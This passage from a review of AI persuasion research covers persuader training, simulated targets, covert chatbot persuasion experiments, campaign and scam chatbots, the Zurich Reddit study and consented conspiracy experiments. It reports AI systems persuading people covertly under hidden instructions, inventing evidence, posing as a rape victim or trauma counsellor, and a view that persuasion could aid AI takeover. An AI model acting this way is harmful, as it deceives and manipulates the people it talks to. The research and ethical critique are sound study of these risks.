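Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*, trained models to choose between 11 persuasive strategies, including flattery, appeals to authority and repetition. The models tried to convince a listener model of a false claim, such as that the German poet Eugen Roth worked in Paris instead of Munich. For each of 3,000 facts, the persuader wrote messages using different strategies, and the researchers recorded which messages convinced the listener. They then used direct preference optimisation, which makes a model more likely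 to produce the better of two answers, and treated the successful messages as the better answers.

"Adaptive" has a narrower meaning here than in other research on conversation. The model chooses a strategy to suit the fact and writes one message, so it never reacts to a reply. This is open-loop persuasion by the definitions used so far.

The results were also weaker than the paper suggests. The fairest test of whether a model has learned to choose its own strategy is its success rate when it isn't told which one to use. On 1,919 new facts, Llama's rate rose from 29.0% to 30.2% after training and Falcon's from 68.1% to 69.6%, while Qwen's fell from 44.4% to 40.8%. Each change has a margin of error of about three points, so the two increases could be chance. Training helped more when the researchers told Llama to use a weak strategy. With flattery, for example, its success rate rose from 20.8%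 to 33.5%.

In these tests each model played both persuader and listener, and the best strategy varied greatly between models. Repetition raised Qwen's success rate from 44% to 55% but lowered Llama's from 29% to 26%. Suggesting that something was scarce or urgent raised Llama's success rate from 29% to 42% and hardly affected Falcon's. A persuader trained on one of these listeners would learn strategies that fail on another, and those strategies might also fail on people.

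Testing the trained persuader on other models is a partial check on whether it has learned only one target's weaknesses. Cheng and You used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, to train a small Llama model against a slightly larger one. Against that target, its three-round gain rose from 0.21 to 0.38 points on the seven-point scale. The gain also rose from 1.34 to 1.67 points against Mistral, which was not used in training, and from 0.80 to 0.86 against Qwen. The persuader had therefore learned more than the weaknesses of one target. But it may still have learned weaknesses that language models share, and the ChangeMyView study suggests that they share many. To rule this out, researchers would have to test the persuader on people before and after training.

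### A simulated target with explicit beliefs

The designers of PersuasionTrace, the platform that recorded how people's beliefs changed over time, tried to make a simulated target less gullible by separating what it believes from what it writes. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* describes a simulator built around a Bayesian network, a set of linked beliefs with a probability for each. For the proposition that social media make people stupid, one related belief might be that short videos reduce attention span. If the target becomes more confident of that, it also becomes more confident of the proposition. The researchers built 27 such networks, averaging about three and a half beliefs each.

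The simulator handles each message in three steps. A language model first splits the message into separate claims and notes which beliefs each claim concerns, whether it supports or opposes them, and how far it relies on logic, emotion or the speaker's authority. A formula then raises or lowers the probabilities of those beliefs, depending on the claim's relevance and on whether the target responds to logic, emotion or authority. Finally, a language model writes a reply that matches the updated beliefs, so the target can't say it has changed its mind unless its beliefs have changed first.

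The researchers compared this simulator with two others. One was a plain language model playing a person with a given starting belief. The other also had a description of the belief network in its instructions, but could update its beliefs in any way.

| Test | Belief network | Plain model | Model with network described | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness, out of 100 | 81.3 | 64.7 | 64.2 | 80.0 |
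| Replay error (lower is better) | 0.143 | 0.145 | 0.145 | 0.151 |
| Bias by side argued | 0.077 | 0.154 | 0.236 | No data |
| Extra movement when the persuader only repeats the claim | −0.069 | +0.076 | +0.098 | No data |
| Rank of that persuader among six | 6th | 2nd | 1st | No data |

GPT-5.4 assigned the human-likeness scores after reading each conversation and the target's belief ratings. It scored the belief network about the same as people, and the other two simulators well below both. Describing the network to a language model made no difference, so the improvement came from the separate updating step. The researchers report 50 conversations per group, although their standard group contained only 32 people.

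A high score from a model judge means that a language model rated the conversation as human-like, but the simulated target may still change its mind for different reasons, or by a different amount, than a person would. The judge's accuracy is also uncertain, because the judge in FAR.AI's test did badly on a 100-step scale. That judge was an older model, GPT-4o, and was rating something else, but nobody has shown that GPT-5.4's human-likeness scores predict how closely a simulator matches people's changes of belief.

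The replay test is closer to what an evaluator needs. The researchers had asked 76 people about the main proposition and several related beliefs before and after they talked to GPT-5. They started each simulator with beliefs similar to a particular person's, ran a new conversation, and compared the outcome with that of a real person who had started from similar beliefs. The error averages three differences, each on a scale from 0 to 1: the difference in final belief in the proposition, in final related beliefs, and in how far the related beliefs changed.

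The belief network had the smallest error, but only by 0.0021, or about a fifth of a point on a 100-point scale, so the plain model was practically as good on this measure. The network's designers call the result a pilot signal because the test used one proposition and few people.

All three simulators did better than the human comparison, which used real people's outcomes to predict those of others with similar starting beliefs. This can happen because a guess near the middle is often closer than another person's outcome. Suppose people are equally likely to finish at 50, 70 or 90. On average, a simulator that always finishes at 70 is wrong by 13 points, while two people picked at random differ by 18. A simulator can therefore have a low replay error even if it treats everyone alike and misses the variety in real reactions.

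The next test checked whether simulators were easier to persuade in one direction than the other. For each proposition, GPT-5 argued in favour to a target that disagreed and against to a target that agreed. When it argued that felons should regain the right to vote, the model that had the network described to it moved from 0.01 to 0.93. When GPT-5 argued the opposite, the same model started at 0.99 and didn't move. The belief network had the smallest bias of this kind. But people may also be easier to move in one direction on some subjects, so the least biased simulator isn't necessarily the closest match to people.

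One persuader wrote only that the proposition was true, or only that it was false, in every turn. On average, it moved the plain model further than GPT-5 did. In one case, the persuader's task was to argue against the proposition that governments should be allowed to censor the internet. The plain target was already almost certain that they shouldn't be, and GPT-5 left its rating near 3 out of 100. After the repetitive persuader had told the target several times that the proposition was false, its rating rose to 92. The test counted this large shift in the wrong direction because it measured movement of any kind.

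The researchers then ranked the repetitive persuader against GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20 and Qwen3.5, counting only movement towards the persuader's side. They ran 405 conversations for each combination of persuader and simulator. The repetitive persuader came second on the plain model, first on the model given a description of the network, and last on the belief network. Gemini 3.1 Pro also looked much less persuasive on the belief network than on the other two simulators.

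This persuader is fully open-loop: nothing the target writes affects its next message. With the plain model as the target, it outperformed four of the five advanced models, all of which could read and answer the replies. Someone who trusted that simulator might conclude that adapting to replies makes a persuader worse.

The rankings depend on the simulator, and a simulator that yields to bare repetition is a poor stand-in for most people. The belief network's formula gives less weight to messages with little logic, emotion or authority, so its resistance to bare repetition was built in and doesn't prove that its ranking is right. No people talked to the repetitive persuader or the five advanced models in this study, so there is no human ranking to compare with any of the three simulated ones.

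### What would show that a simulated target works

The most convincing test of a simulator would be whether it can predict how people respond to persuaders its designers had no data on. The designers would build the simulator from one set of conversations, stop changing it, and publish its predictions for several new persuaders before randomly assigning people to those persuaders. PersuasionTrace's replay test is weaker because GPT-5 was the persuader in all the human conversations.

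How accurate a simulator's predictions must be depends on their purpose. A developer who wants to know which of two models is more persuasive only needs the simulator to rank them correctly, so one that doubled every effect would still be useful. A regulator who wants to know how much a model influences people also needs the size of the effect to be right. Someone studying vulnerable groups needs the simulator to reproduce the spread of reactions, including those of people who aren't persuaded at all.

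A simulator used to study adaptation has to predict the difference in effect between an adaptive persuader and a fixed script of the same length. That difference may be only a point or two, so the simulator could predict both effects fairly well and still get the difference wrong. Its replies also have to reveal about as much as people's do. Adaptation will look too valuable if the simulated target volunteers every objection, and worthless if the target accepts whatever the persuader repeats.

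The test would need more than a handful of persuaders. With four, the correlation between simulated and human effects has to exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant, compared with about 0.55 for 13. Each human result also has to be precise, or random error will change the ranking of persuaders whose effects differ by only a point or two.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this for persuasion in conversation. *Persuade Me if You Can* compared its results with human results for three models, and Doudkin and colleagues compared four strategies. Researchers could start with the 2025 British experiments, which measured the effects of 19 models and eight strategies on tens of thousands of people. A good simulator should reproduce the success of presenting facts and the relative failure of deep canvassing. But a language model whose training data covered those experiments might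 reproduce the findings from memory, so a fair test needs human results that were unpublished when the model was trained.

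## Field studies and systems in use

In nearly all the experiments described so far, researchers paid people to discuss a topic the researchers had chosen. Someone who opens a chatbot to plan a trip chooses the topic, and may never mention the policy that a persuader wants to discuss. A chatbot that is very persuasive in an assigned conversation could therefore have little influence in ordinary use.

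*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) had people in the United States, Canada and Poland talk to an AI that supported a leading candidate in a current campaign. According to Simon, the conversations changed candidate preferences more than traditional video ads do, and relevant facts and evidence persuaded people. Tadepalli describes the effects as several times larger than those of typical political ads. The study shows that chatbots can influence a choice people are about to make, even while rival campaigns compete for their attention. Although the elections were real, the participants had agreed to take part in a conversation that the researchers arranged.

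### Eight weeks with a covert persuader

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, let people choose their own topics. They built a chatbot platform and emailed invitations to 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, of whom 4,423 enrolled. Participants first spent four weeks using the platform for tasks such as planning trips, so that they would get used to it and come to trust it. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups.

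For eight weeks, 1,422 people used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. The chatbot was supposed to argue only when the conversation offered a natural opening, in one or two sentences, and at most once per conversation. Another 1,106 people used the unmodified chatbot. The remaining 632 also used the unmodified chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income as part of the final survey. Everyone earned $4 for each week they held at least ten conversations.

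Velez and colleagues chose basic income as the topic to give the covert chatbot a good chance of persuading people. Few Americans have firm views on it, and it is relevant to everyday conversations about jobs, money and automation.

| Effect, towards the side the chatbot argued | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations | 0.034 (0.000 to 0.069) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
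| Points on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Percentage points on a yes-or-no item | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

The brackets give 95% intervals. The yes-or-no item measures support for paying every adult about $1,500 a month. One open conversation had about ten times the effect of eight weeks of covert persuasion. The covert effect is barely distinguishable from zero, and weekly surveys showed no sign that it grew over the eight weeks.

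The covert chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of the group's 92,308 conversations, or roughly two such conversations per person, and 40% of the group never encountered the subject. Exposure would have been lower if the researchers hadn't intervened after five weeks, when only a third of the group had seen basic income mentioned. They added an economics news story and economic topic suggestions to everyone's version of the platform.

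Other political subjects would have provided even fewer openings. Immigration came up in 0.3% of conversations and abortion in 0.04%, compared with 1.8% for economic problems and 4.5% for everyday money and work topics. Velez and colleagues also cite Anthropic's analysis of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, weeks before the midterm elections. About 0.5% concerned elections or voting, and 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. A broader category that included public policy and social issues made up 5.75%. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that political conversations are longer on average than others in the same collections of chat logs.

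### Why one conversation had ten times the effect

Low exposure explains only part of the difference. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who had at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued its assigned side by 51 percentage points. If the hidden instruction affected only people who received such an argument, the effect on them was

0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

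That is still only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

The covert arguments were also much shorter. Sentences that named basic income totaled a median of 54 words in a covert conversation and 212 in the open one. People in the covert group had about two such conversations each, so they read roughly 120 words of this kind in eight weeks, spread over chats about other things. The open group read more than that in a single conversation focused on basic income.

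The timing of the survey also favoured the open conversation. People in that group rated basic income immediately afterwards, while people in the covert group might have read the last argument weeks earlier. The covert effect was 0.099 standard deviations among people who had an opening for the subject within 24 hours of the survey, and 0.059 among those who had one within seven days. This difference is consistent with an effect that fades quickly, but the people with recent openings may have differed from the rest in other ways.

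Concealment probably wasn't the main reason for the small effect. Before the eight weeks began, Velez and colleagues tested a similar hidden instruction on another subject. They paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which presented either a favourable view or a balanced one. The favourable version shifted attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the covert effect on basic income, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later. A chatbot with a hidden goal can be fairly persuasive once people are discussing the subject of that goal, though views on social media may also be easier to change than views on basic income.

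The experiment can't show how much adapting to replies contributed. The covert chatbot waited for an opening in what people wrote, but its instructions allowed only one brief mention. If someone replied that basic income would stop people from working, it could say little in response. The open chatbot could respond to every objection, but it also said more, made its arguments in one sitting and did not hide its aim. The small covert effect is therefore not evidence that adapting to replies has little effect. A direct test would insert either a prewritten argument or one that responds to the person's message, at the same moments and the same length. It would need far more than 3,160 people, because even the total effect was barely detectable.

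Velez and colleagues also tested whether more exposure led to more persuasion. They used people's conversations in the first four weeks to predict how many openings each person would provide. The third of people with the most predicted openings had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 in the bottom third, but they were not persuaded more. However, the experiment could easily have missed a difference. If the effect had grown in proportion to exposure, it would have been about 0.05 standard deviations in the top third and 0.02 in the bottom third, and each third's estimate has a margin of error of about 0.06.

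Some participants noticed the persuasion. Compared with people who had the unmodified chatbot, the covert group found the platform slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it (differences of 0.11 to 0.13 standard deviations), but they did not use it measurably less during the eight weeks. Velez and colleagues argue that a company that pushed harder would be easier to catch and would lose customers. That seems likely for arguments as visible as those in the open conversation, but the experiment did not test any level of visibility between the covert and open versions.

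### What it costs to start a conversation

A political campaign that doesn't own a popular chatbot has to find people who are willing to talk to one. In 2025, Chen and colleagues measured the cost of doing this by buying ads on Meta's platforms that invited people to chat. They spent $199.74 and got 55 conversations in which the person wrote at least one message. With computing costs, each conversation cost $3.68. In their survey experiments, about 5 percentage points of the persuasive effect remained after a month, so they calculated

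$3.68 ÷ 0.05 ≈ $74 per persuaded voter

Offering people $1 to talk reduced the cost per persuaded voter to $53, and recruiting them from a paid survey panel reduced it to $48. For comparison, Chen and colleagues estimated that a video ad costs 5 cents per view and $100 per persuaded voter.

This comparison makes chatbots look cheaper than they probably are. For the video ad, the researchers assumed that its effect in the real world would be only 1% of its effect in their experiment. They made no such reduction for the chatbot. The 1% figure was the lowest estimate from 12 experts they consulted, and the median was 14%. With the median, the ad would cost

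$0.05 ÷ (0.05 × 0.14) ≈ $7 per persuaded voter

The same reduction would raise the chatbot's cost from $74 to more than $500. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's effect, because people recruited through Meta engaged with it less than survey panel members did.

Reach was a bigger obstacle than cost. Of the 8,253 people who saw the ad offering $1, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages in a conversation. At that rate, showing the ad to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes.

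### Campaign chatbots in the 2026 midterms

American campaigns used chatbots to text voters before the November 2026 elections. In most cases a person wrote the first message and an AI took over if the voter replied, according to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*. Deseret News (2026) reports that one vendor, Convos, trains its models on a candidate's website, past remarks and favourite talking points. Convos worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and by July 2026 had reached about half of its target of more than 100 for the year. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes a Democratic candidate in West Virginia who was "personally pretty against AI" but used the chatbots to make people feel listened to. The chatbots also record what voters care about, and some try to change voters' minds.

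These systems are closed-loop persuaders in real use, but the available figures cover only how many people replied and how long they stayed engaged. Vector Political, another vendor, told NPR that 5% to 10% of people respond and that 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. It also said that it had sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one conversation per 100 texts. These statements could both be true if many people received several texts, or if a reply such as "stop" doesn't count as a conversation. Tadepalli cites a campaign in which 1.7% of the targeted voters responded and 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is 170 to 340 of every 100,000 voters targeted.

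None of these figures shows whether anyone changed their mind or their vote. People who talk to a candidate's chatbot for an hour may have supported the candidate already. A campaign could measure the effect by leaving a random group of voters off its texting list and surveying both groups later. It could also measure part of the gain from adaptation by sending a fixed series of texts, instead of the chatbot's answers, to some of the people who reply.

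California and North Dakota require campaigns to tell voters in the first message that they are talking to a virtual assistant. If Tomaino is right that people argue less with a partner they think is an AI, this notice could make the chatbot more persuasive. It could also lead more people to ignore the message.

### A week of conversations modelled on scams

Criminals also use chatbots for long conversations. In romance-baiting scams, a scammer spends weeks or months gaining someone's trust online and then persuades them to put money into a fake investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) draws on 145 accounts from insiders and reports that criminal groups increasingly automate the first contact and early trust-building but still leave the final request for money to their most skilled staff.

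The paper also describes a small experiment on the trust-building stage. Participants texted with two partners for at least 15 minutes a day over seven days. They thought both partners were people, but one was an AI agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. Of the 22 participants who finished, 46% installed the app recommended by the AI and 18% installed the one recommended by the human. Participants also reported significantly more trust in the AI partner.

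The gap in installations amounts to about six people. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human partners recommended a puzzle app, so some people may simply have found one more useful. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training who chatted as part of their ordinary work, so they had less reason to try hard than real scammers do. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than handing over savings.

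The persuader in this experiment could use what it learned for longer than in most others. The agent kept summaries of earlier days, so something a person wrote on Monday could influence a message on Friday. But the human partners could remember earlier days too, and participants sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the AI, whose company one participant called "almost addictive". The AI's success might have come from good use of those messages, from having more contact, or from its constant friendliness.

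### Repeated conversations with the same system

Repeated contact could matter even if each conversation has only a small effect. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the effect of a single conversation mostly disappears within months, but a chatbot that people use every day could renew it. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) argues that a few interactions are unlikely to change strongly held views, so testing for such changes may require long studies with many interactions.

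Several recent studies use this format, though most do not measure persuasion towards a chosen position. In *Talk2AI*, 770 Italians discussed the same subject with the same model every week for four weeks, and reported after each session how far they had changed their minds. Everyone talked to a model, so the study has no control group to show how much their views would have changed without these conversations. Only 814 of the 2,644 people who registered completed all four sessions, and those who disliked the conversations were probably more likely to leave.

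*Tailored to you* (2026) comes closer to separating personalisation from adaptation. For five days, 992 people asked a model for advice. One version had access to their answers to an earlier survey, another to their previous conversations, and a third to neither. The survey version was personalised in the sense used here, while the version with a memory could respond to things people had said days before. People who used either tailored version sought advice and shared information differently from those who used the third. However, the study was about people's relationship with the AI, and the models were not meant to persuade them of anything.

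A chatbot can also influence people over time without arguing for a position. One study in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) randomly assigned 1,400 Americans to a sycophantic AI, a challenging one, a neutral one or no AI. Those with an AI discussed personal problems with it in 12 sessions over three weeks. The sycophantic AI made dealing with other people seem harder and less rewarding. If people respond by taking more of their problems to the AI, it gets more opportunities to influence them.

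People can become attached to a new chatbot fairly quickly. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, gave an unfamiliar chatbot to 110 people who already had an AI companion. By the third week, participants saw it much as they saw their own companion. The four weeks of ordinary use before the basic income experiment may therefore have been enough to build some familiarity. In that experiment, the covert effect was 0.060 standard deviations among people who trusted the platform beforehand and 0.021 among those who didn't, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

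### Do the missing effects mean low risk?

Tadepalli, like Simon, doubts that AI's success in experiments carries over to the real world. He points to the 2026 midterms, in which campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads. Republicans spent about 90% of this, but polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. He also notes that none of the five foreign influence operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject reached a substantial audience.

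Most of this evidence concerns ads and social media posts, which are open-loop. It also can't distinguish a weak chatbot from a strong one that few people talk to. Suppose a campaign texts every voter, 1.7% reply, and the chatbot shifts support among them by 21 percentage points, as in the open conversations about basic income. The overall change would be

1.7% × 21 ≈ 0.4 percentage points

Nobody could detect that in an election where the polls were off by four points. The results are therefore good evidence that chatbots didn't sway large numbers of voters in 2026, but they show little about what happens in the conversations that do take place.

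Linch, who shares these doubts, gives the lack of visible effects more weight than the experiments and rates current AI somewhere between an average person and an average professional at persuasion in a broad sense. But Linch thinks experiments may underestimate the models they test, partly because ethical rules limit what researchers can try. As evidence, Linch cites a covert experiment on Reddit in which a model did better than in OpenAI's own tests. In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (2026), Linch argues that AI could soon exceed the best human persuaders and that this ability may be important in many of the earliest ways AI could take over, which would make the lack of effects today not very reassuring.

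Other researchers expect exposure to grow. Chen and colleagues think chatbots will very likely become more persuasive as people come to trust and form relationships with them, but add that sustaining such long-term use would be expensive. That expense falls mainly on outsiders such as campaigns. A company with a popular assistant already has people's attention, and Velez and colleagues note that its opportunities will grow if people use chatbots more in their daily lives.

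In the basic income experiment, the estimated effect was only about 0.07 standard deviations, even among people who received the covert arguments. More brief mentions probably wouldn't produce a much larger effect. That would probably require people to discuss the subject at length, as they might if they asked an assistant they trusted how to vote. Such requests are rare at present, and the people who make them choose the subject themselves, so the experiment can't show how easily an assistant could sway them.

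An AI's effect on people's opinions may also be a poor guide to its effect on what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) finds that the effects of AI conversations on attitudes and on behaviour were uncorrelated. In one of its studies, a strategy based on information about the issue was among the best at changing attitudes and the worst at getting people to act, for example by signing a petition. A campaign that copied the strategy that changed opinions most in experiments might therefore gain few votes, and a different strategy could affect turnout or donations without changing opinions much.

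## Ethical limits on experiments with people

Researchers often can't ethically test the kinds of influence they most need to measure. Persuasion is no longer fully covert once a consent form describes it, and researchers may not talk volunteers out of their savings to test how easily people can be persuaded. An ethics committee can read a leaflet before any participant does, but it can't read an adaptive chatbot's messages in advance, because the chatbot writes them in response to the participant's replies.

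### What the rules ask of researchers

Researchers who experiment on people normally have to get participants' informed consent, keep the risks small and submit their plans to an ethics committee. They may withhold information or mislead participants if they have a good reason, but must then explain the deception in a debriefing.

In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, describes when researchers may study people without their consent. The risks must be no greater than those of daily life, there must be no other way to answer the question, and the knowledge must be valuable enough to justify the study. Researchers must also tell participants as soon as possible, explain their reasons and let them withdraw their data. Research within a community needs permission from whoever is responsible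 for that community, such as a school's administration.

Asking for consent can change the result of a persuasion experiment. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* quotes the misinformation researchers Gillian Murphy and Ciara Greene, who wrote in 2023 that people may behave differently once they know that what they read might be misleading. Many researchers therefore tell people they are in a study but leave out some details. The consent form for *The Hidden Puppet Master* mentioned "mild persuasive language" and explained that a full description would make the results less valid. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), participants knew they would talk to a chatbot that imitates a human, but not which conversational strategies it would use. Participants in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* learned only afterwards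 that their partner was a language model.

Warning participants could distort the measured gain from adaptation, even if every group gets the same warning. Warned participants may reply more guardedly, which gives an adaptive persuader less to use but doesn't affect a fixed script. Researchers could measure this distortion by giving a randomly chosen half of each group a fuller warning.

Ethics review is harder to adapt because the committee approves a prompt rather than a fixed script. In the last of the 2026 conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, models wrote about 2,580 words per conversation to 1,272 people, or about 3.3 million words in total. One person reading 250 words a minute could check them all in about 220 hours, but only after the participants had read them.

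American ethics committees have nevertheless approved such work fairly readily. MIT's committee classed the conspiracy experiments as exempt, a category for low-risk research that doesn't need full review. Yale's and Columbia's committees did the same for the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues. Its participants had consented to the possibility of persuasion before the chatbot began arguing covertly.

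### The University of Zurich experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich used AI to argue with people on Reddit's r/changemyview without telling them. Users of this forum, described earlier, award a "delta" to comments that change their view. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' summary of their results, describes three versions of the AI. A generic version was given only the post. A personalised version was also given the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had inferred from up to 100 of their earlier posts and comments. The researchers trained a third version on comments that had won deltas.

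For each post, the system wrote 16 candidate replies and a model picked the best. A researcher checked each comment, and semi-automated accounts published them after a delay of 10 minutes to three hours. The accounts commented on 1,061 posts, and the researchers discarded those that were later deleted, leaving 478.

The generic version earned deltas for 17% of its comments and the personalised version for 18%, compared with 3% for human comments. Profiling people without their knowledge was among the most intrusive parts of the experiment, and it made no clear difference to how often comments earned deltas. The comparison with humans is weaker than in a randomised trial because human commenters chose which posts to answer. The experiment also couldn't measure the gain from adaptation because it had no fixed message for comparison.

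The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment in March 2025, and the moderators told users in April. The moderators reported in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025) that the AI had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The forum bans undisclosed AI, and the moderators would have refused permission. They also complained that the researchers had switched from the "values based arguments" in their application to personalised ones without consulting the ethics committee again.

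The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rules but argued that the subject was important enough to justify doing so. They said that people on the forum ask for arguments against their own views, and that revealing the AI would have made the study impossible. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, they also said that none of the comments advocated harmful positions.

Part of this defence is sound. Covert AI accounts are a real threat, and paid volunteers in a survey may react differently from people who think they're talking to a fellow user. As a more ethical alternative, the moderators suggested working from a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, as OpenAI had done. But a downloaded copy can't show whether an unsuspecting person changes their mind. The experiment by Velez and colleagues isn't a full substitute either, because its participants knew they were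 using an AI. Hackenburg and colleagues came closer in their 2026 experiments by getting people's consent but not telling them whether their partner was human.

The need for secrecy doesn't justify the invented identities. Researchers read every comment before it was posted and could have rejected any that claimed to come from a rape survivor. False life stories may also have made the comments more persuasive, which makes the results harder to interpret. Hurst thinks the trauma counsellor persona alone probably took the study out of the low-risk category, but admits that a committee might not have foreseen the persona.

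Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University, who asked whether people would still trust that they were talking to humans on the forum. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, rejected the idea that deceiving people without their consent was low risk.

The university's position shifted. Its ethics committee first told the moderators that it had formally warned the lead researcher, that the risks were minimal and that the findings were too important to suppress. The committee had no power to block publication. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the committee had called the plan "exceptionally challenging" in 2024 and had given the researchers non-binding advice to justify it better, inform participants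 as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. The university later told Swissinfo that the lead researcher had left before the study began and that responsibility lay with the researchers. The researchers' summary mentions the committee's approval but not its reservations.

The researchers eventually apologised to the forum's users, dropped their plans to publish and stopped using the data. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, Reddit's chief legal officer called the study "improper and highly unethical". The company also prepared legal demands. The ethics committee announced stricter reviews and said it would consult online communities before future experiments.

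No user had voiced suspicion, so the researchers concluded that AI accounts could blend in easily. But Reddit had removed 21 of their 34 accounts, according to Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded*.

### Persuading people of conspiracy theories with their consent

Costello and colleagues also exposed people to falsehoods, but they obtained consent first and corrected the falsehoods afterwards. They warned participants in the consent form that information in the study might be inaccurate, and participants knew they were talking to an AI. Each of 3,996 American adults named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Only people who answered between 25 and 75 could continue. An automated check classified 91% of their theories as false and 2% as true.

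The researchers then randomly assigned each person to a model that argued for or against the theory. The model was allowed to invent evidence in three of the four experiments and had to use only accurate arguments in the other. The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, and the fourth used newer models from four companies.

| Model | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | Change when arguing against it |
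|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, accurate arguments only | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

These are changes from before the conversation to after it. The researchers did not include a control group because earlier experiments with the same format had found almost no change in people who discussed something else. The fourth new model, GPT-5.2, mostly argued against the theory even when told to argue for it, and lowered belief by 14.0 points.

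Some people's beliefs changed far more than the average. In the first experiment, about 7% of people moved at least 40 points towards a conspiracy theory when the AI argued for it, compared with 16% who moved that far away when the AI argued against it. People who had heard the case for a theory also became more inclined to believe other conspiracy theories. Their trust in AI rose by about half a point on a seven-point scale, slightly more than among people whom the AI had argued out of a theory.

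Everyone who heard the case for a theory then received a correction in two stages. They first read that the AI might have used false or fabricated information and confirmed that they understood. They then talked to a fresh copy of GPT-4o, which used the whole earlier conversation and the persuader's instructions to rebut each false claim. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. With standard GPT-4o, it fell by 15.4 points and ended 3.2 points below the start. One participant wondered whether the government used aircraft trails to control people's behaviour. Their belief rose from 49 to 99 after the persuasive chat and fell to 10 after the correction.

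### How far a debriefing can be relied on

These results are encouraging because simply telling people that the AI had lied might have left its arguments in their minds. But participants gave their final ratings immediately after the correction, and some of the false belief could return if they later remember a vivid claim and forget the rebuttal. Participants had also just confirmed that the AI had probably misled them, so some may have lowered their ratings to show that they had understood.

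An average fall below the starting point doesn't mean that everybody recovered. Suppose 90% of people finish 10 points below where they started and 10% finish 30 points above it:

0.9 × (−10) + 0.1 × 30 = −6 points

That is close to the average in the first experiment, but one person in ten would leave with a much stronger false belief. For a safety check, the share of people whose false belief grew stronger is a better measure than the average.

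The third rating also covered only the theory people had discussed, so it didn't measure whether the correction reversed the rise in trust in AI or in belief in other conspiracy theories. A correction that rebuts false claims may also fail to address statements that are true but misleading. GPT-4o still increased belief when it had to be accurate, partly by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out context.

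The correction was also closed-loop, since the second model could respond to the earlier conversation and the person's new replies. A fixed text might have worked just as well, but the researchers didn't test one separately. They could randomly assign people to a written or a conversational correction, compare the ratings, and then give everyone the full corrective conversation before they leave.

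Most debriefings are simpler. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), participants talked with an AI about feminism, then saw its instructions and learned that it might have given them inaccurate information. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), the source of the quiz experiment described earlier, participants learned the correct answers and whether their persuader had been human. Akbulut and colleagues used a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz. The quiz tested whether people understood the explanation, but someone can know that a fund was fictitious and still favor risky investments because the chatbot encouraged them.

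### Safeguards during the conversation

A debriefing comes too late for someone who gets upset halfway through a chat, and people who close the browser early may never see it. Some researchers reduce the possible harm in advance. *The Hidden Puppet Master* used fictional everyday scenarios, and Google DeepMind's study used invented charities and sums of a few dollars. Researchers can also simulate the person being persuaded. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) generated both sides of the conversation to avoid psychological harm, but simulated people may not react as real people do.

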